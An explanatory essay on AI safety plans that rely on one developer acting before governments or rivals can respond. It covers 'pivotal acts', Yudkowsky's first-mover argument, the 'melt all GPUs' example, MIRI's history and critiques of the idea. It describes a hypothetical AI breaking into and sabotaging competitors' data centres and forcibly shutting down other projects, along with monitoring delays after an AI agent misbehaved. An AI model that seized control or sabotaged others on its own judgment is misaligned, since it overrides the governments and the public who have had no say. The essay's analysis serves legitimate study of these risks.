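# Safety plans that depend on one developer acting before governments or rivals can respond

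## What it means for safety to depend on acting first

A pre-emptive strategy is a plan for keeping a dangerous technology safe that works only if one actor completes a decisive step before others can object to it, block it or copy the technology. The best-known examples concern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the actor is usually a company and the others are governments and competing developers.

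Suppose a company finishes testing a new AI system that beats human experts at research, programming and breaking into computers. Its staff believe that the system will do only what they ask. Two competitors are about four months behind, and the company thinks neither of them knows how to make such a system safe. The new system could break into the competitors' data centres, ruin their training runs, and do it again whenever they restart. The company has told no government. If it tells one, officials might forbid the attack, take the system for themselves or spend the four months deliberating, and somebody might warn the competitors. But if the company acts in secret, a handful of executives will be acting for the whole world on their own, possibly mistaken, belief that the system is safe.

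In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, AI researcher Andrew Critch describes acquaintances who argue, sometimes jokingly, that the only or best way to reduce the risk of human extinction is for a team with safe AI to shut down everyone else's projects by force. Critch thinks their arguments are flawed and says that successful AI labs do not seem to share the view. Writers on AI safety call such a step a pivotal act, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as a good event that settles a win or drastically raises the chance of one.

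### The AI terms involved

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant domains. The company in the example may have neither, since its plan requires only a system that is superhuman at the tasks involved in the attack.

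Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call the problem unsolved and report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary commercial models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. This matters for the example because the company's confidence presumably rests on similar tests.

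Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its own more capable successors, could turn a small lead into a large one. According to the reasoning set out by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the speed of human experts no longer limits progress, so the developer with the best systems improves them fastest and its lead keeps growing. A developer far enough ahead to impose its will on all others would have a decisive strategic advantage. Some strategists expect that a state in this position could end every other AI programme by threat or force, though *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats the technical possibility of such an advantage as deeply uncertain.

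Observers disagree about how far AI self-improvement has already gone. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that some saw the early stages of a feedback loop and others saw something more like a better programming language. Pistillo and colleagues cite a later estimate by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still set the higher-level directions and made the consequential go/no-go decisions.

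### Four marks of a pre-emptive strategy

A plan counts as pre-emptive if it has all of these:

- One decider. A single company, laboratory, state project or individual can take the step without anyone else's agreement.
- A vanishing benefit. The good that the step promises disappears if others have time to respond to it.
- Costly reversal. Once the step is complete, undoing it costs others so much that they may simply live with it. The usual term for such a change is a fait accompli.
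- Safety as the reason. The actor justifies the step by the harm it will prevent.

The company's plan depends on acting first because a warning would let competitors disconnect their machines or finish their own AI first. Its executives decide alone, and their only justification is that somebody else's AI would be unsafe. Competitors could rebuild what they lost only at great expense, and the company's system could then ruin it again.

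A pre-emptive strategy loses its benefit if other people can respond in time. Of its features, this is the one people most easily misread, because it looks like ordinary urgency. A surgeon may have to operate within the hour because an infection is spreading, but the operation would still work if someone objected to it. A pre-emptive strategy has to be carried out before other people respond. A rough test is to imagine that everyone affected hears of the step well in advance and is free to respond. If the step would still do its good, the plan is not pre-emptive, however urgent it is.

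Safety as the reason concerns the argument that the actor offers. It says nothing about sincerity, which outsiders can rarely check anyway.

### Near cases

Several familiar kinds of action resemble the company's plan without having every mark.

| Case | One decider | Vanishing benefit | Costly reversal | Safety as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company racing for profit | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | No |
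| Whistleblower | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firm that pauses alone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Emergency shutdown under existing law | No | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Secret project of an elected government | Disputed at home, yes abroad | Often | Depends on use | Sometimes |

A company racing for profit also wants to beat its competitors. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That prediction alone is a claim about market position, not a safety argument. In practice, commercial and safety reasons mix. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a company that set out both to build carefully and to succeed commercially, and worries that holding back could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Once a company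 says that it must win because the alternative winner would be dangerous, it is making a safety argument, and its race needs to be judged as a safety plan.

Whistleblowing also doesn't depend on acting first, but for a different reason. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence, according to the newsletter Turing Post. Such an accusation is one person's decision, is motivated by safety, and cannot really be taken back. But a warning does good only if other people respond to it, and it is more useful when they have more time to respond. Some leakers do hurry to publish before an employer can get an injunction, but they do so to make sure the warning reaches everyone else.

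A firm that pauses alone also wants others to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (pretraining is the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the next. The company can reverse either decision at any time. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland calls for a much bigger pause, partly to show China that the firm is serious and open the way to a negotiated slowdown. On this view, the benefit grows as others react. The standard objection to pausing alone is that others will respond too little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that if only the cautious stop, everyone else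 carries on.

Emergency shutdowns look closer to pre-emption, since one official may order them within hours for the sake of safety. But where a statute provides for the order, the legislature has made much of the decision in advance, and the official uses a power that others granted and can withdraw. The official is trying to act before the hazard causes harm, and the operator can usually restart once the order lapses. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create such a power for AI. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Representative Ted Lieu's office, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). The bill was still a proposal in November 2026. An official who ordered the same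 shutdown without legal authority would be much closer to pre-emption.

A secret state project is harder to classify. If an elected government orders its laboratories to build the first superhuman system and then use it to disable foreign projects, someone with recognised authority has given permission at home. Whether that is enough is debatable, because if the legislature, the courts and the voters know nothing, the group that decided may be no larger than a company's board. There is much less to debate abroad. Foreign governments had no say, and if their response would have defeated the plan, it has all the defining features of the company's plan. A project that builds the system but never uses it against anyone lacks one of these features, because it does not create a situation that is hard to reverse. A project that seeks national advantage and makes no claim about safety lacks another,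 because safety is not its stated reason for acting.

### Awareness, decision and enforcement

To stop a step, an institution must learn that it is under way (awareness), decide what to do about it (decision), and enforce that decision (enforcement). Each of these takes time, and an actor may complete the step during any of them.

Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the company's monitoring system flagged misbehaviour by one of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, even though OpenAI controlled the run. A government, working from outside the company, would normally need more time at every stage.

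A government can stop a company's attack on its competitors only if the total time it takes to find out, deliberate and enforce an order is shorter than the attack. Suppose the attack takes 30 days. A government that finds out on day 20, deliberates for 25 days and needs another 10 to enforce its order will act on day 55. If the company informs the government at the start, the government will act on day 35, still too late. If it finds out on day 20 but uses emergency powers to cut deliberation to two days, it will act on day 32, also too late. It will act in time, on day 12, only if it has both early notice and emergency powers. So a company can be entirely open with officials and still be following a pre-emptive strategy, if it knows that they cannot act in time.

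The causes of delay differ too. Awareness is delayed when developers control the information. Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies report on the automation of their research voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own measures, so policymakers cannot compare them.

Decisions can stall even when everyone knows the facts. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A large volume of cases can also stall decisions. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, an incident sets off 5,000 automated flags at a company whose staff review about 50 cases a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog takes nearly two years, even though the monitors detected everything promptly.

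Governments need a way to enforce a shutdown order. The AI Kill Switch Act has a provision for each delay. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would require companies to report incidents, allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown, and require companies to build the technical capacity to carry it out.

Surprise protects an actor only until others learn what it has done. A reader commenting on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asks what the successful team is supposed to do the next morning, when every government regards it as an enemy and can start rebuilding what it destroyed. Even after acting first, the team must withstand enforcement or make reversal too expensive to attempt if it wants to keep the result.

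### Governments and rivals

Governments and rivals respond in different ways, so a plan may be fast enough to beat one but not the other. Governments can forbid a step, seize the technology or punish the people responsible. Rivals can copy the technology, speed up their own work or try to sabotage the leader. The leader's protection against copying is its lead, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. In the opening example, the lead is four months and the attack takes 30 days, so no competitor can build an equivalent system before the attack is over. But disconnecting a data centre takes an afternoon, so the company worries more about a leak than about its competitors' research.

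A real case from December 2026 shows the difference between the two groups. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They kept their methods and the exact dates of discovery to themselves. The government had time to respond before other developers or the public heard about the findings. The companies wanted defenders to have time to adopt newer standards that do not share the weaknesses, so this was not a pre-emptive strategy. A company that kept such a discovery secret to break into its competitors' systems would be very close to the opening example.

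Openness can also favour rivals over governments. When a developer publishes a new training method, every competent competitor can learn it the same day, while a regulator may need months to work out its implications.

The governments that might respond include more than the developer's own. A company that tells Washington what it is doing has still not told Beijing, and may have made Beijing's position worse. When a state runs a secret project, foreign governments are both rivals that might build the technology themselves and institutions whose consent a treaty would have required.

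## The argument that one actor should move first

One of the earliest full arguments for a pre-emptive strategy comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000. Yudkowsky (2006) circulated a draft chapter in *Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists. Oxford University Press published the chapter as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote about "Friendly AI", a system whose goals do not include harming people and stay that way even if it can rewrite its own code. This is roughly what researchers now call aligned AI.

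### How many people have to cooperate

In the chapter, Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing a risk by how much cooperation they need:

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so one person or a small group can ruin it.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the members of the United Nations.
- A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

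He thinks unanimous strategies are unworkable, though people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but they take decades, and he warns that history books mostly record the movements that had some success. He says local strategies are usually the most plausible, and that raising $100 million is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. This comparison slightly overstates the local strategy's advantage, because $100 million only pays for an attempt at the task, while the political change is already a result.

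The right strategy for AI depends on what a single AI can do. A majoritarian strategy could work if the first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones. Researchers would copy each other's successes, and laws could require them to publish their safety methods or could punish those whose systems did damage. Some would still make mistakes, but civilisation would survive them. Yudkowsky also describes an easy local strategy, in which a single Friendly AI, working with human institutions, could hold off any number of unFriendly ones.

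### The first-mover effect

Both of those scenarios assume that the first powerful AI is not a catastrophe in itself. Yudkowsky doubted this. He describes a possible first-mover effect, in which the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the character of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold. The effect rests on two assumptions:

- The first AI past the threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly.
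- If it is Friendly, it can prevent hostile AIs from arising or from harming people, or find some other way to secure humanity's survival.

The threshold could be the point where an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, before any other project is strong enough to resist. It could be fast manufacturing, in which one AI invents nanotechnology six hours before its competitor and uses it to shut the competitor down. Or it could be a resource that only one AI can take, such as control of the internet's computers. Yudkowsky's historical example is humans, who were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology.

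Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to explain why slow AI research could still lead to a sudden jump. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor layer by layer and started it in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Once it was running, each neutron produced on average 1.0006 more. About 1,200 generations passed every two minutes, and 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is about 2, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have halved instead. Likewise, steady research might eventually produce an AI in which each self-improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement.

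The analogy shows that a smooth input can produce an abrupt output, but not that AI will behave this way. The multiplication factor of Fermi's reactor barely changed during the run, whereas an AI's improvements might get harder to find as it uses up the easy ones, and its factor could fall back below one.

If there is a first-mover effect, then in theory safety becomes a local problem, which one team can solve by getting Friendly AI right once. But the team has to succeed on its first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard, and Yudkowsky considered this technically very difficult.

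In Yudkowsky's worst case, one AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs, and no AI is powerful enough to stop researchers from building more. He compares this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. AIs that deliberately stop improving at a fixed level wouldn't help unless they could prevent others from building AIs without that limit. Only a strategy that everyone followed would work, so humanity would be doomed. He thought this case unlikely.

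As a hypothetical example, if each new project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 50 projects without one is about 36%. This assumes that the risk stays the same for every project. If developers learned from each project and the risk halved every time, the total risk would stay below 4% however many projects followed. So the case for stopping further projects depends on how fast safety knowledge spreads, as well as on how bad the worst outcome is.

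Yudkowsky had a fallback in case AI improved without sharp jumps. He thought it should then be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly, and that the technical work would still be useful. Planning for slow-growing AI instead seemed worse to him, because such a plan would fail catastrophically if a first-mover effect existed. He compared his approach to designing a bridge for trucks, since such a bridge will also carry cars.

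This is a good argument for doing difficult safety research early. I would not extend it to the rest of a pre-emptive strategy, though.

A team that has worked in secret and told no government would be badly placed to lead a cooperative effort if the expected jump in AI capabilities never came.

### Six premises and a moral condition

The same reasoning can apply to other dangerous technologies, and to companies or states as well as to an AI. In general form it needs six premises:

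1. One careless project could cause a global catastrophe. If none could, other people would have the chance to contain the damage and learn from it, as they do after a plane crash.
2. One developer can gain enough power to prevent that catastrophe. Otherwise arriving first achieves little. The writer of *Winning arms races* asks what America would actually do with AGI if China were a year behind: hack Chinese projects, lobby the UN to approve air strikes, license the technology to China, or just enjoy the economic growth?
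3. Rivals will not detect or block the move. If they see it coming, they can protect themselves or attack first. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns of this "first-strike instability" and concludes that a takeover by a single AI must not even become a plausible possibility.
4. Institutions cannot act in time. If they can, the developer should report the danger and let them deal with it.
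5. The developer is right that the act is good and its system safe. If it is wrong, it is itself the careless project, and a very powerful one.
6. The result will stand. If others can undo it, the developer has bought a delay and made enemies.

The argument also requires that the developer be morally permitted to act for people who have not agreed. Without that permission, the act would be wrong even if all six premises were true. Similarly, a surgeon who knows that an operation would save a patient's life still may not operate if the patient is competent and refuses.

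Yudkowsky's two assumptions cover most of premises 1, 2 and 6, and his examples of AIs that win by hours or days support premise 3. His remark that political change takes decades is an early version of premise 4. But his classification concerns which strategies would work, so it doesn't address the moral condition.

The argument for moving first requires all six premises to be true. A developer that thinks each is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all six at about 53%. At 80% each, the chance falls to about 26%. Some errors would also do much more harm than others. If institutions could have acted, the developer has usurped their role needlessly. If its system is unsafe, it may cause the catastrophe it meant to prevent.

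The premises can also work against each other. Secrecy makes rivals and governments less likely to respond in time, but it also keeps out the experts who might discover that the system is unsafe. And institutions that respond too slowly to stop the careful developer will usually fail to stop a careless one as well.

### Could many good systems contain a bad one?

Premise 1 looks weaker if many aligned AI systems could keep a single bad one in check. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has suggested that the "good guys" could counter misuse with more powerful defensive AIs. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* gives two conditions for this to work. Developers must learn to align the defensive systems reliably, which they cannot yet do. These systems must also keep a strong strategic advantage, even if making them safe reduces their performance somewhat.

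Numbers alone don't guarantee that advantage. Suppose that aligned systems control 95% of the world's computing power and one bad system controls the other 5%. The defenders then have 19 times as much as the attacker. That is enough if stopping an attack takes about as many resources as mounting one, but not if it takes 100 times as many, as it might with an engineered disease that is easy to spread and hard to cure. Yudkowsky thought that attackers had held the advantage for most of history. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he points out that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and that nations still have no shield against a nuclear explosion and rely on deterrence.

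*Don't put all your eggs in one basket* proposes that a developer release several AI designs at once, while none is strong enough to control the others, and try to improve the odds that the eventual winner or winners are friendly. This spreads the risk only if a single failure is survivable; otherwise, each additional design adds another chance of a fatal failure.

A more political version appears in *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book that expresses the hope that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) sets this hope against Yudkowsky's objection that AIs with different goals might cooperate so well that they function as one. They could check each other perfectly and still form a government that humans could not check. This problem is serious if none of the AIs reliably cares about people, but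 less so if most of them do and only one is bad, as LeCun's suggestion assumes. Even then, the good systems might have to coordinate closely to win, and a coalition with uncontested power would amount to a single ruler, which philosophers call a singleton.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the first-mover effect more directly in a 2008 exchange that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson doubted that one small project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Farming and industry each greatly sped up economic growth, but other people copied the innovators and traded with them, so the gains spread. He also thought that intelligence depends on a large stock of knowledge and many separate tools, too much for one team to produce alone. AI developers would therefore have good reason to share and buy from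 each other, and a single bad system would face many others of similar strength.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI could do without most of this. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says that a well-designed mind would need much less data and computation than a human. A small group of programmer-teachers and, later, a large pool of electronic data would be enough. Past a certain point, the AI could keep making large improvements to itself, so its progress would no longer depend on the rest of the economy.

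Later evidence partly supports each of them. *The Problem*, a more recent statement of the case for rapid progress, describes how Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game from scratch in three days. This is good evidence that AI can pass quickly through the range of human ability. But Go has exact rules and a program can practise against itself, while much scientific research has to wait for experiments. A program's fast improvement also doesn't show that its developer will stay far ahead of others.

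On that second question, the record so far looks more like Hanson's picture. Today's leading systems come from several large companies and learned from enormous quantities of human writing. No small team has pulled far ahead of everyone else with an unusually efficient design. It is unclear whether this will last once AI does most of the research.

Even if Hanson is right about all this, premise 1 could still be true. A review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the volume that contains Yudkowsky's chapter, calls some of Yudkowsky's claims about speed implausible but notes that his argument requires only that a first-mover advantage be important, which depends only weakly on speed. A careless project could also cause a global catastrophe without taking over anything, for instance if its AI helped someone start a pandemic. Premise 1 is therefore plausible, mostly because attack may take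 far fewer resources than defence.

Hanson's objections are stronger against premise 2. If no project can outgrow the rest of the world, a careful one can't either. Destroying things generally takes less power than protecting everyone from destruction, so it is quite possible that one careless project could cause a catastrophe that no careful project could prevent. This is the card-deck case, which Yudkowsky considered unlikely.

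### The plan to build Friendly AI first

For more than a decade, the Singularity Institute planned to act on this argument. It was founded to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim more cautiously, as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", an older name for runaway recursive self-improvement. But Yudkowsky still generally expected the institute, or a group very like it, to build the AI. In a 2013 discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, MIRI's side argued that some strategic insights would come only from trying to build such systems.

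From about 2015, MIRI's researchers scaled the plan down, thinking less about an AI that would run the long-term future and more about a limited one that could carry out a single pivotal act. In 2020 the institute said that its main new line of research had largely failed. By September 2021, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky was calling the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had written in his 2008 chapter that halting a technology tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible.

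Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued against the plan since 2004, wrote in 2025 that people had enough reason to reject it at the time. He disagreed that the plan had been reasonable and that alignment had just turned out to be too hard. He thinks a small team would have had to settle deep ethical questions for everybody, and might have missed "illegible" safety problems, which are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. Its members could have ended up with enormous power, and they would have exposed the whole world to a risk that most people did not want. Dai had already argued in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* that such a team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to so many philosophical problems.

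His best evidence comes from cryptography. Researchers have published security proofs for widely used systems, had the whole field examine them, and discovered years later that an assumption was wrong. Cryptography is simpler than alignment, and its researchers have a strong tradition of publicly attacking each other's work. A small team working on alignment quickly and in secret would have neither advantage, so its repeated checks would provide little assurance. This makes premise 5 hard to establish for the kind of developer that premises 3 and 4 require.

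One respondent, who described his comment as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy, accepted that most of the problems Dai raised were real but thought they were unavoidable. He argued that a large international project would probably have the same blind spots and would also put a few people in a position to seize power. If the project waited for the world to agree, somebody else would build the AI first. Dai preferred to delay AI and use embryo selection or cloning to produce more exceptionally able researchers. The respondent was unconvinced, because he thought these researchers would speed up dangerous AI research as well as safety research.

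Another respondent said that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right for a group with a genuinely aligned system to go first. He wanted both a solution that had survived comprehensive scrutiny and a sane process for governing its use. Dai replied that people are biased towards seeing themselves as careful and others as reckless, so almost any developer could convince itself that it qualified for this exception. He would be more comfortable if thousands of leading researchers had examined the system over years or decades. That standard seems reasonable for a step of this size, but a developer that met it could not take its rivals by surprise.

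A third defender still wanted to build Friendly AI as fast as possible but no longer aimed to do so before anyone else. On this view, governance only provides more time, and the lasting solution has to be technical. Such a project could publish its work and cooperate with others, so it would not be pre-emptive in the sense used here.

The early plan may also have influenced the companies now building advanced AI. A commenter in *Wei Dai's Shortform* suspects that some of their leaders still believe they must build a friendly AI first and use it to stop the others, and that this belief drives the race. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj wonders whether being right about the technology led the effective altruism movement to help build it. Dai points out that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in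 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The respondent who had played devil's advocate objected that this was an effect of publicity about powerful AI, and that MIRI could have pursued the same plan without the publicity. He doubted that DeepMind's founders had ever expected MIRI to build a powerful AI, let alone before they did.

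## Pivotal acts and the objections to planning one

From about 2015, MIRI's researchers wanted a limited AI that would perform a single pivotal act. Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment, defines this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice this means an action that ends the danger from unaligned AI or makes a good outcome far more likely.

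### A deliberately narrow term

A long enough chain of reasoning can make almost any useful work seem to matter for human survival. Suppose a researcher asks a funder worried about extinction for an AI safety grant to study driverless lorries and unemployment. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but the study would be one tiny influence among thousands on how nations get along. Arbital calls this a bait and switch, because people raise money by citing the risk of extinction and then spend it on ordinary research.

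A pivotal act has to change the situation directly and substantially. Arbital's candidates include a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, and a way to make the best human minds much smarter than anyone alive today. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis don't count, because neither solves the alignment problem. Making a billion dollars on the stock market doesn't count either. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would be a borderline case.

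The cut-off excludes some actions that could be among the best anybody has ever taken. In the card-deck image, Arbital counts a change in the odds of a good outcome from 10% to 90% as pivotal, but not one from 50% to 51%. Yet with eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.

The word "pivotal" originally covered disasters too, so an AI wiping out humanity also counted as a pivotal event. This often left researchers without a clear term for actions that secure a good outcome. By late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for good events and "existential catastrophe" for bad ones. The narrower definition makes it easier to ask how hard a pivotal act would be, since destroying the world is presumably much easier than saving it.

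But the change also makes success part of the definition. If a company attacks its competitors with a misaligned AI and everyone dies, it has not performed a pivotal act. A developer can therefore only decide to attempt one, and it has to judge the attempt without knowing how it will turn out.

A pivotal act need not be pre-emptive. An effective treaty, for example, might be pivotal, and it would work with everyone's full knowledge. But in the debate over AI companies, people mostly use the term for a plan to shut down all other AI projects by force.

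### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times speed

One of Arbital's main examples involves no attack on anyone. Some developers have an AI that can design and build very advanced machinery, but they have restricted it from modelling human minds in any detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, a process called uploading. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

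In one calendar year, each researcher would have 10,000 years to think, for a combined 500,000 researcher-years. A single day would give each of them about 27 years.

Hiring 500,000 ordinary researchers for a year would produce the same total, but it would be much less useful for a problem in which each step depends on the last. The uploaded researchers could build on 5,000 years of earlier work, which nobody hired for a year could do, and they would have practically unlimited time to check it. But they would still have to wait for the outside world, and would experience a month-long experiment as a wait of more than 800 years.

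Arbital calls uploading the fifty researchers pivotal because it would change what success depends on. Without the upload, they would be racing at normal speed against everyone else. Uploading them would not save the world by itself, because they might never solve alignment.

Wei Dai's standard is that thousands of leading researchers should examine a system over years or decades. The example allows enough time but has too few researchers. The same fifty people would check one another for 10,000 years, and they could share a blind spot the whole time. It is also unclear whether a human mind would stay sane for that long.

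### "Melt all GPUs"

The best-known example is much more violent. In a September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that even in the best case there would be only three months to two years in which very few developers had AGI, and that somebody would have to use that time to prevent the rest from destroying the world. He said that every act he knew of that was powerful enough lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can propose in public without being dismissed.

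Yudkowsky used "melt all GPUs" as a stand-in for the act he had in mind, which he did not name. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that train and run most advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he calls the example a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would need to be. He does not advocate it, because the machines involved would have to work all over the open world, with far too many details to get right. He thought the unnamed act would be easier to align but just as unacceptable politically.

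The stand-in let him discuss how much power an AI would need while truthfully telling anyone who was shocked that he had no plan to do it. There may be a good reason not to name the real act, since publishing it could make it impossible to carry out. But readers then have to take the most important part of the plan on trust, because nobody else can check whether the unnamed act is really easier or what it would do to people who got in its way.

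### Too weak to help or too dangerous to run

*AGI Ruin* also explains why the act would have to be so drastic. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers hold back, weaker ones will gain the ability later, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. The leader can't solve this by building something harmless. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sponge, which is very safe but does not prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

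A weak AI may be "passively safe", meaning it could not do serious damage even if its goals were bad. Yudkowsky argues that no passively safe AI could perform a pivotal act. If people could stop every dangerous project with their existing abilities, they could do it now without waiting for AI, but nobody has found a way. The AI would therefore have to do something its builders could not work out for themselves, against opponents roughly as capable as those builders. An AI that can do this can also do enormous harm, and only its alignment would prevent that harm. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively keeps it stable.

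The central dilemma is that a pivotal act is supposed to provide time to solve alignment, but the developer must already have solved a good part of alignment to carry it out.

Trial and error would not help much. A developer can train an AI on millions of harmless tasks, but it can't let the AI practice disabling the world's chips, because people would notice the failed attempts. The AI would therefore have to behave well on a dangerous task very unlike its training.

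The plan is not quite circular, because an AI needs less alignment to do one job than to run the whole future. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could do the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also told Ngo that he would want it to think about engineering and avoid subjects such as human psychology and the design of other AIs. The developer therefore needs a partial solution to buy time for a full one, but Yudkowsky didn't think even the partial solution was close.

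Ngo proposed instead that the AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous, since the AI would have to write AI code and understand people in great detail. Ngo replied that an AI might understand the world very well without trying to change it, and suggested a system that only proved theorems.

Yudkowsky did not rule that out. He said there would be a plausible way to save the world if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of one hard conjecture. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and no catastrophe followed. This supports Ngo's view that an AI can far surpass people in one field before it becomes lethal. It doesn't resolve the dilemma, because proving theorems won't stop a careless developer.

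The weakest step in the argument seems to be the inference that people could already do anything a weak AI could help them do. People may be unable to stop dangerous projects today because governments are unconvinced of the danger. A fairly weak AI might supply the evidence that convinces those governments, without overpowering anybody. Yudkowsky dismisses proposals to improve public understanding as far too feeble to stop the next laboratory. He may be right, but that is a judgement about politics, which needs different evidence from a claim about what machines can do.

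### How much time the act would buy

Even a successful act might not buy much time. According to *AGI Ruin*, holding back only delays the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. Suppose a team destroys most of the world's advanced chips and then takes no further action. Manufacturers start to rebuild, and researchers keep improving algorithms on older machines. If the computing power needed for a dangerous AI halves every year, it will fall to about a thousandth of the original amount after ten years.

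To keep the time it had gained, the team would have to keep finding and disabling new machines until somebody solved alignment, so a single act would become an ongoing system of surveillance and force.

Pressure could also come from inside the team. If the act works and no other project can ever start, the team controls the only powerful AI in the world, and its members may disagree about what to do next. Some might point out that roughly 60 million people die every year, many of whom a superintelligence might save. Others might fear that a government will seize the system, or that a colleague will use it first. Even without competitors, they could easily end up building something far more powerful within months.

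How useful a delay is depends on what the developer does with it. Six months would give the fifty uploaded researchers 5,000 subjective years each. The same delay would do little for a team that had planned to start thinking about alignment after the attack.

### What the intention does to a company

Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that merely planning a pivotal act does harm in the years before any act takes place. A company that intends to shut down everyone else has to hire people who want, or can at least tolerate, a hostile relationship with the rest of the world. Critch expects other organisations to distrust such a company and refuse to work with it.

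He also expects the staff to distrust each other. A small group of friends might keep up a feeling of "us against the world", but a growing company has employees who barely know each other, and some leave for competitors. When new staff express ordinary doubts, their colleagues may suspect them of being about to betray the plan. If the company gets a powerful technology, people who have prepared for years will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can defend against it, and that pressure will make it harder for them to judge well whether an AI is safe.

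In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that a chief executive should find such employees unnerving, because people willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against their own employer.

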